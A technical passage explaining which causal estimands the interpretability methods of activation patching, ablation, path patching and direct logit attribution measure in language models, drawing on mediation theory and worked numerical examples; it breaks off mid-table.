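*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) shows that, without stronger assumptions, the interventional indirect effect fails the criteria that a measure of mediation should meet. Suppose a drug changes aspirin intake only in patients whose recovery doesn't depend on aspirin. Then the drug helps nobody through aspirin. But the interventional indirect effect is not zero, because random draws give some of these patients' aspirin doses to patients who do respond to aspirin. Andrews and Didelez add that interventional direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect.

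Separable effects are another alternative. Their definition assumes that the treatment has two parts, one acting only through the mediator and the other only through other paths, as if a manufacturer could remove the ingredient that causes headaches. This makes the effects testable in principle, but not necessarily easier to estimate. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) finds that, when the mediator has unmeasured confounders, the tightest bounds on separable effects are the same as the known bounds on natural effects.

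### Why a network avoids the identification problem

In a patching experiment, a pair of prompts takes the place of the patient and, as Vig and colleagues noted, can undergo any intervention. The weights don't change and the outcome comes directly from the logits, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. Noising therefore gives Y(a, M(a′)) for each pair. In the invented example, this would show whether the true average was 50% or 0%.

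Cross-world independence may well be false for a set of prompts, but the calculation doesn't use it, because the researcher computes the natural effect for each pair of prompts and then averages the results. Unmeasured confounding doesn't arise either, because the researcher chooses both the prompt and the activation.

This depends on keeping the pairs together. If the inserted activation comes from a random corrupted prompt instead of the pair's own, the average becomes an interventional effect. A component can then appear to matter even if it transmits nothing relevant between the prompts of any pair, as aspirin did in the random-draw example.

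### The recanting witness

A path-specific effect is the effect of a treatment along a chosen set of paths, while all other paths carry baseline values. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates it with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Even a complete set of experiments can't identify how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would then have to affect survival as it does with AZT, but affect antibiotic use as it does without AZT. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be identified, because in the paper's diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

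The same structure appears in a graph with three variables after the treatment A. L responds to the treatment, M responds to L, and Y responds to both L and M:

A → L → M → Y

A → L → Y

To measure the effect along the first path alone, M must receive the value that L takes with the treatment, while Y must receive directly the value that L takes without it. Avin and colleagues call L a recanting witness because its story changes from one path to the other. They prove that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when there is such a variable, using two populations with three equally common types of patient:

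| Type | Population 1: L untreated, L treated | Population 2: L untreated, L treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a treatment affects a variable L, which affects both a mediator M and an outcome Y. M copies L. Y is 1 if L or M is 1, and otherwise depends on a fair coin. In one population, two thirds of patients have L = 1 only if untreated, and the rest only if treated. In a second population, one third have L = 1 either way, one third only if untreated, and one third never. In both populations, L is 1 for two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients, and all possible experiments give the same results. But if M receives the treated value of L and Y receives the untreated one, Y is 1 for everyone in the first population and for only five sixths of patients in the second.

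In a transformer, the residual stream corresponds to L. It feeds into every head and MLP and also bypasses them, so each has a recanting witness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suspect that patching doesn't isolate a component's own contribution.

The theorem concerns what one can infer when each patient shows only one value of L, so it doesn't support this suspicion. In a network, the researcher can record L on both prompts of a pair, which is like reading the table above row by row. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the pure indirect and pure direct effects are path-specific effects, and compute both from the usual four runs. The recanting witness therefore doesn't prevent the computation of any path-specific effect in a network.

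A recanting witness doesn't explain interactions either. A purely linear network has no interactions, even if it contains a recanting witness. Pearl's patient, who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin, shows a strong interaction, but his case involves no variable like L.

The researcher still has to choose which paths to measure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference directly, while a later head reads its output and subtracts 0.8. Patching the first head and letting everything after it recompute gives an effect of 0.2. Sending the change along the direct path alone, as path patching can do, gives 1. Both numbers are exact. The first predicts how the output changes when the head's value changes, and the second measures the head's direct contribution to the logit difference.

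### States that no prompt produces

Andrews and Didelez mention the objection that natural effects are meaningless in medicine because no well-defined intervention produces Y(a, M(a′)). In a network, the intervention is well defined, but it may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls an activation "counterfactual" if the component would not take it on the given input without intervention. This includes activations from other prompts, which the component does sometimes produce and which are unusual only in combination with the rest of the model. It also includes averages over many prompts, which the component may never produce. If a head's output is always 1 or −1, for instance, its average may be 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the averages Wang and colleagues used to remove heads define no pure indirect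 effect or mediated interaction, because no input produces them.

Unusual combinations can matter a great deal. In the earlier invented model, r and m are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose they are equal on every prompt that the model ever receives, and the output gains a fourth term:

Y = r + 2m + 3rm − 4(r − m)²

The new term is zero in every ordinary run, so the model's behaviour on real text doesn't change. But it lowers the output of both patched runs by 4. The pure indirect effect falls from 2 to −2, the total indirect effect rises from 5 to 9, and the interaction rises from 3 to 11. These numbers correctly describe what the network does in the patched runs, but they are a poor guide to how it produces its ordinary answers, because most of the interaction comes from a mismatch that never occurs in ordinary runs.

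### Which prompts the average covers

An average effect also depends on which prompts are averaged. Vig and colleagues changed words like "nurse" to "man" and defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". When they separated professions stereotyped as female from those stereotyped as male, the average total effect for GPT-2 small was 129 in one group and 15 in the other.

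They also tested models on Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations. For their main results, they left out sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. On the development set, this raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249 for GPT-2 small, and from 0.012 to 0.118 for a smaller, distilled version of GPT-2. Selecting prompts that show the behaviour is reasonable for finding out how it arises, but the resulting average is a poor measure of how common or strong the behaviour is in general.

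Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching supports claims about average changes over the tested prompts, but that applying the result to other prompts requires further argument. For example, a component that changes how often a model refuses harmful requests in one test set may not do so for a new kind of jailbreak. Mueller recommends more diverse prompts and a separate test set that differs from the first in controlled ways.

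### What the contrast between prompts changes

Changing "nurse" to "man" specifies a gender, but it also removes the profession. A neuron that mediates the effect may carry information about gender, profession, or both. The patching result still correctly measures the effect of changing one word to the other, but this is not the effect of gender alone.

The same problem occurs with naturally varying text. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns concepts from those changes cannot separate them. The researcher needs examples in which one changes without the other, because more prompts of the same kind won't help.

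In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024), Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues tried to correct for topic when locating the source of toxic language. They had Bloomz and Phi-3-mini complete prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. They then sorted the prompts into three topics by clustering their embeddings. The share of toxic answers ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% across the topics for Bloomz, and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini.

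One study estimated how much of the effect on toxicity passed through each MLP (by its count, 25 in Bloomz and 33 in Phi-3-mini). It recorded activations during ordinary runs instead of patching them, and reweighted the data to make prompt and topic statistically independent. After this adjustment, the MLPs differed less, especially in Bloomz, so responsibility for toxicity appeared to be spread over more of the network.

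The result is a useful warning but weak evidence about where toxicity arises. Estimating effects from ordinary runs requires the same assumptions as human studies. One of them, positivity, requires that any prompt could occur with any combination of activation and topic. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail because the prompt determines the activations, and they compressed both prompts and activations to 25 dimensions to reduce the problem. The prompt also determines the topic, because the topics are clusters of prompt embeddings. They describe the experiments as preliminary and had not yet tested whether disabling the MLPs they identified reduces toxicity. A patching study could address the same concern more directly by pairing prompts on the same topic.

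Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim from common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure partly reflects the field's loose vocabulary. Typically, researchers use a patching result to describe some components as "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other components might produce the same change.

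They place patching on the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, which concerns the effects of interventions, and reserve the third for what would have happened in a particular case. This distinction is less sharp for a fixed network than they suggest. A researcher can find out whether ablating a head would have changed the answer to a particular prompt by ablating it and running the prompt again. Their caution matters more for claims about concepts, because no number of runs can show that a vector stands for honesty if honesty always changes with something else in the prompts.

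## Which effect each intervention measures

Three choices define an intervention on a model's internals: the prompt the model runs on, the value that replaces a component's output, and the later parts of the model that may respond to the change. The estimand, the exact quantity that an experiment measures, depends on all three. Papers nevertheless report the results of very different choices under the same few names, such as a component's "effect" or "importance".

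### Denoising and noising

Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt a′ with the component's clean output, and noising runs it on the clean prompt a with the component's corrupted output. Every later component recomputes its output, so the result includes the component's effect on the logits through all routes.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising the total indirect effect. They split the residual stream at the component's layer into two parts. For an attention head, h is the head's own output. Everything else in the stream is r, which consists of what arrived from earlier layers and what the layer's other heads add. Replacing h doesn't change r, because neither the earlier layers nor the other heads read from this head. Later layers receive only the sum r + h, so the output is some function Φ(r, h). If r′ and h′ are the values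 on the corrupted prompt, then

denoising effect = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The rest of the stream stays at its corrupted value r′ in the first comparison and at its clean value r in the second. The proof for an MLP is the same, except that r is the stream that enters the MLP.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, uses the same labels. Sufficiency and necessity here depend on the values around the component and are not fixed properties of it. Denoising tests sufficiency when everything around the component has corrupted values, and noising tests necessity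 when everything around it has clean values.

Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows how much total and pure indirect effects can differ. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word stops the model from predicting "Prize". Denoising restores the prediction only when applied to the neuron. Denoising the head fails because it brings "Nobel" to a position where "Peace" is missing. If the output is 1 for "Prize" and 0 otherwise, all four parts have a total indirect effect of 1, but only the neuron has a pure indirect effect of 1.

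Someone who saw only the denoising results might conclude that the model doesn't need the head, although the neuron's stored clean output depends on the head. Denoising can therefore succeed by restoring only a cross-section of a circuit, while noising also reveals the parts before and after it.

The choice of prompts also affects the two methods differently. Heimersheim and Nanda find that denoising tends to miss components and noising tends to flag too many, and that using prompts that differ in only one respect reduces both problems. Advice based on one method may not apply to the other. Zhang and Nanda, for example, tested only denoising when they compared metrics and kinds of corrupted prompt, and left the comparison with noising to later work.

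### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement between the two methods with a pair of simple circuits. Components A and B both feed a component C, and only C affects the output. In an AND circuit, C is active if both A and B are active. In an OR circuit, one of them is enough. If 1 stands for the clean value and 0 for the corrupted value, patching A gives these results:

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
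|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects of A follow by subtraction, and those of B are the same:

| Effect of A | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | 1 | −1 |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND circuit and neither input of an OR circuit, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods find C. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR circuit twice has "denoising" where "noising" would be correct.) Pearl's patient, who needs both the drug and the aspirin, corresponds to an AND circuit. Redundant heads, one of which takes over when another fails, resemble an OR circuit. Noising either head alone changes nothing, but noising both would destroy the behaviour.

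A circuit can count as AND or OR depending on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Suppose a component promotes "Paris" if two heads both carry information about the Eiffel Tower, and "Rome" otherwise. If the Eiffel Tower prompt is clean and "Paris" is the right answer, this is an AND circuit. If the Colosseum prompt is clean and "Rome" is the right answer, it is an OR circuit, because Colosseum information from one head is enough to promote "Rome". The interaction changes sign because the researcher has reversed the metric as well as the prompts.

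Effects in the gates are also all or nothing. In the earlier invented model, Y = r + 2m + 3rm, the interaction is positive, as in an AND circuit, but patching the mediator has an effect in both directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads with quite different roles in GPT-2 small can have interactions of the same sign, so the sign alone doesn't identify the circuit.

### Ablation to a fixed value

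Ablation replaces a component's output in order to remove its information. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of prompts. Each needs an ordinary run and an ablated run on the same prompt, and mean ablation also needs the runs that supply the average. For a replacement value m, the estimand is

ablation effect = Y(a) − Y(a, m)

The effect of ablating a mediator on the clean prompt is generally neither a natural effect nor a controlled direct effect. In the invented model, r and m are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating the mediator to 0.3 lowers the clean output from 6 to 2.5. This effect of 3.5 differs from both the pure indirect effect, which is 2, and the total indirect effect, which is 5. The controlled direct effect with the mediator held at 0.3 also requires the output on the corrupted prompt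 under the same ablation, which is 0.6, so it equals 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9.

A controlled direct effect compares two prompts with the mediator held at the same value, whereas an ablation changes the mediator and keeps the prompt the same. An ablation on the clean prompt therefore measures an influence of the prompt only if the ablation value m happens to equal M(a′), the mediator's value on prompt a′.

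Ablation therefore also detects components that do the same thing on both prompts. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with grammatical agreement. Swapping activations between "The key" and "The keys" reveals neurons that respond to the difference between singular and plural. Ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely relative to "are", even though the neuron has no general role in agreement. They describe replacing activations with a constant as having high recall and low precision, because it finds most of the relevant components along with many irrelevant ones.

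Zero isn't a neutral value for most components, but Mueller makes an exception for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any time, so zero is a feature's normal value. A mean is usually closer to what later layers receive, but it depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over sentences about Mary and John keeps whatever those sentences share, much of which an average over general text would remove.

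Using a mean activation also leaves the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction undefined, because generally no single prompt produces both that activation and a matching state of the rest of the model.

Suppose the average in the invented model covers two corrupted prompts. On one of them r and m are both 0, and on the other r is 0.5 and m is 0.6. The mean activation is 0.3, so mean ablation again lowers the clean output by 3.5. To calculate a "pure" effect of moving the mediator from 0.3 to 1, the researcher would have to choose a value of r:

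| Value chosen for r | "Pure" effect, (2 + 3r) × 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0, as on one prompt | 1.4 |
| 0.25, the average | 1.925 |
| 0.5, as on the other prompt | 2.45 |

The actual pure indirect effects for the two prompts are 2 and 1.4, and none of these choices gives their average of 1.7. The total indirect effects are 5 and 2, and their average equals the mean-ablation effect of 3.5. They match only because the output is linear in m when r is fixed, which is rarely true of a language model. A researcher who wants both effects should patch with each corrupted prompt separately and then average the results.

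### Resample and optimal ablation

Resample ablation inserts the component's output from another real prompt, but authors differ over which one. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the term as another name for noising. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use it for a prompt x′ that the researcher draws at random, independently of the prompt x on which the model runs. The estimand is then the average of

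Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

over random pairs. For each pair, this is the total indirect effect of switching between x′ and x. The average doesn't isolate any particular difference between prompts, because two random sentences about giving something to a friend may differ in the names, the place and the object.

Li and Janson argue that most replacements do two things at once. They delete what the component would have conveyed about the prompt, and they may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that it never met in training. To reduce this second effect, they replace the output with the constant m\* that does the least damage over a set of task prompts:

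m\* = the m that minimises the average of L(ablated model's output on x, ordinary model's output on x)

Here the loss L measures how far the two outputs differ. Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best single constant, because such a replacement is a random choice among constants.

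Suppose the invented model's task consists of its clean and corrupted prompts in equal numbers, and the loss is the squared change in output. The average loss is 12.5 for zero ablation, 7.25 for resample ablation and 3.6 for mean ablation. The best constant is about 0.86, with a loss of 1.7. It is closer to the clean value of 1 than to the corrupted value of 0 because the same error in m adds more to the loss when r is 1.

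Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. As a reference, they used noising with a version of each sentence that had random new names. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation caused only 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation did.

| Ablation method | Rank correlation with noising | Median loss of optimal ablation, as a share of this method's loss |
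|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

Li and Janson attribute the extra loss of the other methods entirely to spoofing. This is true by their definitions, since every constant deletes the same information about the individual prompt. But an optimal constant can also supply something useful that all the task prompts share. If a component has the same output on every prompt of the task, its optimal-ablation loss is zero, even if the model would fail without that output. Optimal ablation therefore measures how much the model benefits from the component's variation between prompts, not whether the component could be deleted.

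### Path patching

Path patching changes a component's output only along chosen routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from pairs of heads to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

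The input x appears four times on the right, once for each path through the network. They give each appearance its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

A researcher can then change x₃ alone, which patches the path through both layers and leaves the other three paths unchanged. For example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input, with x = 1 for the clean prompt and x = 0 for the corrupted one. The output is 12 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

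| Path | Effect by noising | Effect by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Through f₀, then f₁ | 8 | 4 |
| Through f₁ only | 5 | 1 |
| Through f₀ only | 2 | 2 |
| Through neither | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 |

Neither sum equals the total effect of 12, because the two paths that meet in f₁ interact when it squares their sum. Ordinary noising of f₀ changes both paths that contain it and gives an effect of 10. Path patching separates this effect into 8 through f₁ and 2 directly to the output, but a path's effect can still depend on what the other paths carry.

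The estimand is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the corresponding change for a whole component the natural indirect effect, which follows Pearl's definition because their baseline is the prompt on which the model runs. If that prompt is the clean one, the experiment is noising, and it measures the total indirect effect with the sign reversed.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look identical in ordinary patching. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it.

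Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mainly use the method to test whether a proposed set of paths accounts for a behaviour. They give every path outside the set a value from a different input and measure the average absolute change in the result. One test concerned induction, in which a model that has read "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In the simplest explanation, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a token that followed the current one earlier in the text, and copies it.

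They tested this explanation on a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. An attention head has three inputs: queries and keys, which determine which positions it attends to, and values, which determine what it copies from them. On their scale, 0% means that an explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means that it reproduces the model's loss on every example.

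| Paths kept | Values | Queries | Keys | All three restrictions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest explanation | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
| With extra paths through first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The simplest explanation is therefore seriously incomplete, even for this small model. However, the scores average absolute changes, so an increase in loss on one example can't cancel a decrease on another. This means the scores are not shares of an indirect effect.

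### Freezing later components

Another way to isolate a path is to patch a component and hold everything after it at the values from the clean run. If L stands for the outputs of all later components, the estimand is

frozen-layer effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), L(a))

Measuring the component's direct effect requires the two ordinary runs and a third run on a, in which the researcher sets M to M(a′) and L to L(a). Only the component's direct contribution to the final residual stream can then change the logits. The rest of the noising effect, Y(a, M(a′), L(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)), passes through later components.

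Direct logit attribution estimates such contributions without any patching. The last step of the model divides the final stream by a scale s, which depends on the stream's size, and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the logits. Let w be the vector that converts the scaled stream into a logit difference. A component's contribution is then

w · M(a) / s

A single run gives this number for every component. It equals the effect of zero-ablating that component while the later components and the scale are frozen. Subtracting the same expression for M(a′), with the same s, gives the frozen-layer effect between two prompts.

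Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, consider it reasonable to hold the scale fixed for most components, since patching one changes the final scale only slightly. They warn that this approximation may fail for zero ablation in the last few layers, which contribute most of the final stream's size.

With the later components and the scale fixed, a logit difference is a linear function of M. The component can't interact with anything in this calculation, so finding no interaction isn't evidence that it acts independently in the full model. The result also doesn't predict the effect of removing the component, because later components would respond and might compensate.

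### The eight interventions compared

In the table, m̄ is a mean activation, x and x′ are random prompts, and "ordinary runs" are runs without any intervention.

| Intervention | Runs | Estimand | Question it answers | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Ordinary runs on a and a′, patched run on a′ | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), the pure indirect effect | How much clean behaviour returns if only M is clean? | An effect of zero means that the model doesn't use M. |
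| Noising | Ordinary runs on a and a′, patched run on a | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), the total indirect effect | How much clean behaviour disappears if only M is corrupted? | The effect is M's own contribution, whatever the rest does. |
| Zero ablation | Ordinary and ablated runs on a | Y(a) − Y(a, 0) | What changes if M outputs nothing? | M must carry information that distinguishes the prompts. |
| Mean ablation | The same, plus runs for the average | Y(a) − Y(a, m̄) | What changes if M has its average output? | The effect has a pure part and a mediated part. |
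| Resample ablation | Ordinary runs on x and x′, patched run on x, for many pairs | Average of Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) | What changes if M reflects a random other prompt? | The effect concerns one particular difference between prompts. |
| Optimal ablation | Ordinary runs on the task prompts, many ablated runs to find m\* | Lowest average loss with M held constant | How well can the model do if M doesn't vary? | A loss of zero means that the model doesn't need M. |
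| Path patching | Ordinary runs on a and a′, a run that mixes them by path | Effect of switching only the chosen paths | How much of the prompt's influence follows this route? | The path contributes the same amount whatever the others carry. |
| Freezing later components | Ordinary runs on a and a′, patched run with L(a) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), L(a)) | How much does M change the logits directly? | Removing M would change the output by this amount. |

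### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In mediation analysis, the prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator, so the direct effect is everything that bypasses the component. Much research on circuits instead treats the component as the treatment and later layers as the mediators. The component's direct effect is then what it adds to the logits without their help. The same comparison can therefore have two names:

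| Comparison | Prompt as treatment | Component as treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | total indirect effect | total effect |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), L(a)) | path-specific effect | direct effect |
| Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | pure direct effect | no counterpart |

Lieberum and colleagues use the second terminology in their study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, chooses the letter A, B, C or D in multiple-choice questions. Using direct logit attribution on 128 prompts, they found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects. They then patched each of the 45 with its output from a question that had a different right answer, and measured the change in the logit of that answer's letter.

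The "total effects" from this patching matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that were too strong. Conversely, one head in layer 24 had a large total effect mainly because it helped later heads find the right letter, so a ranking by direct effect alone would understate its role.

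"Total" here means that the measurement includes every route from the component to the output, not that the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. The metric tracks the answer to the question that supplied the activation, so if that question is a, the experiment is denoising. The study's "total effect" of a component is therefore the prompt's pure indirect effect through that component.

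The study's two measures also have different baselines. Direct logit attribution compares a component's output with zero, while the patching experiment compares it with the output on another question. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right letter and subtracts 1 from each of the others. Its direct effect under direct logit attribution is 3. Patching its output into a question with a different answer would change its contribution to the relevant logit from −1 to 3, a difference of 4, even if no later component responded. A gap between the two measures therefore may not be due to later layers.

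The outcome can be another component instead of the logits. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "total-effect path patching", which replaces one head's output in a clean run and measures how much a later head depends on that output. A strong connection of this kind doesn't show that either head affects the answer.

Earlier work on the causal effects learned by neural networks used a third arrangement, in which the treatment and the mediators are all input features. Kancheti and colleagues defined controlled direct, natural direct and total effects for this case.

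Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) added an indirect effect in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*. It is a pure indirect effect because the feature itself is held at its baseline. One of their examples is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education in the world, but an ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so changing status does not change education. Reddy and colleagues therefore added such connections and trained them with the rest of the network.

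Both papers leave the hidden layers out of the causal graph, so a feature's influence on the prediction through the network's neurons counts as direct unless it passes through another feature. In a patching study with one of those neurons as the mediator, the part of this influence that passes through that neuron would count as indirect.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, study a related quantity, the partial dependence plot. It shows a model's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value and the others keep their values from the data. The difference between two points on the plot is a controlled direct effect averaged over the other features. Kancheti and colleagues use the same average in training.

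Zhao and Hastie point out that the plot has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, which estimates the total effect of a variable in the world. This interpretation requires that the model be accurate, that the other features account for all common causes, and that the feature of interest affect none of the others, so that none of them is a mediator. In an example with Boston house prices, they assume that air pollution meets these conditions. If pollution also drove richer residents away, the plot would leave out the resulting fall in prices, because it holds the other features at their observed values.

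## Measuring how far one component's effect depends on the rest

A component's pure and total indirect effects differ by the mediated interaction, so measuring that interaction requires patching in both directions.

### The procedure

For each prompt pair, the researcher records the output metric in the clean run, the noising run, the denoising run and the corrupted run, and computes

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

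In the Eiffel Tower example, the invented logit differences for these runs are 4, 1, −2 and −3, so the interaction is 4 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 2.

Effects vary a lot between prompts, so the next step is to average over many pairs. With N pairs, the average has a 95% confidence interval of

mean ± 1.96 × SD / √N

where SD is the standard deviation of the interaction across pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs for their main study of GPT-2 small. If the standard deviation were 0.8, the interval would be ±0.05 with 1,000 pairs and ±0.22 with 50. The interaction should be computed pair by pair before averaging, because both indirect effects come from the same prompts and their errors are not independent.

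A narrow interval describes only the average interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the pure indirect effect's standard deviation across pairs was larger than its mean for 22 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues assigned to their circuit. An interaction of +2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half would average zero, even though the component's effect depends on the rest of the model on every pair. Reporting the standard deviation or the average absolute interaction would reveal this. If all 144 heads had an average interaction of zero, about seven intervals would still exclude zero by chance, so the size of an interaction matters more than whether its interval excludes zero.

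The last step is to rank all components by average total indirect effect and again by average pure indirect effect, then compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't measure the size of the interactions. If every component's total indirect effect were twice its pure one, ρ would be 1 despite large interactions. It also gives all components equal weight, so it can be low because many components have tiny effects and are ranked almost at random. For this reason, it is worth also checking whether the two rankings agree at the top.

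### The interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived a formula that explains what makes an interaction large or small. Let z be the residual stream just after the component adds its output, and let Ψ(z) be the output metric as a function of that stream. Between the corrupted and clean prompts, the component's output changes by d and its bypass, meaning everything else in the stream, changes by b. If z′ is the stream in the corrupted run, the four runs correspond to four points:

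| Run | Stream |
|---|---|
| Corrupted | z′ |
| Denoising | z′ + d |
| Noising | z′ + b |
| Clean | z′ + d + b |

These points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the interaction is

[Ψ(z′ + b + d) − Ψ(z′ + b)] − [Ψ(z′ + d) − Ψ(z′)]

Each bracket is the effect of adding d to the stream. The first starts from the clean bypass and gives the total indirect effect, while the second starts from the corrupted bypass and gives the pure indirect effect.

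The derivation makes the two changes gradually. Let s go from 0 to 1 as the component changes, let t go from 0 to 1 as the bypass changes, and write g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sd + tb). Each bracket is then the integral of a slope:

total indirect effect = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂s (s, 1) ds

pure indirect effect = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂s (s, 0) ds

The difference between them depends on how much the slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1. That change is itself an integral, so

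interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt

By the chain rule, the second derivative inside the integral is dᵀH(z)b. Here H(z) is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of Ψ at the point z, which describes how Ψ curves. Since d and b are constant, they can move outside the integral:

interaction = dᵀ H̄ b

where H̄ is the average Hessian over the parallelogram. The equation is exact, even for large changes, provided that Ψ has continuous second derivatives. The usual softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions satisfy this condition. A ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not, although the interaction itself is still well defined.

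In the invented model Y = r + 2m + 3rm, we can treat the stream as the pair of numbers (r, m). The second derivative with respect to r and m is 3 everywhere, and both numbers change by 1, so the interaction is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, as before.

The formula also sets an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ length of d × length of b × greatest curvature in the parallelogram

The interaction is therefore small whenever the changes are small and the curvature is moderate. It can also be small when the changes are large, because the function may not curve in the relevant directions.

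The interaction is exactly zero under any of these conditions:

- The component's output is the same on both prompts, so d = 0.
- The bypass is the same on both prompts, so b = 0. This also covers a mediator that has no bypass, such as the entire stream.
- The effects of the two changes simply add up throughout the parallelogram. This includes the case where Ψ is affine there, meaning linear apart from a constant.

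The third condition allows strong nonlinearity. For example, Y = r + m² has no interaction because only m appears in the nonlinear term. An interaction can also be zero when none of the conditions holds, if positive and negative curvature cancel in the average.

As a check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The formula predicts this if the average curvature stays roughly constant along the way, though it doesn't require constant curvature.

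### How well the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of attention heads on several tasks, using exact patching in both directions. One was indirect-object identification, the task about Mary and John, with two kinds of corrupted prompt. One kind exchanges the two names, and the other, called ABC, uses three different names, so there is no right answer. Another task, Greater-Than, uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. Its corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01.

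| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
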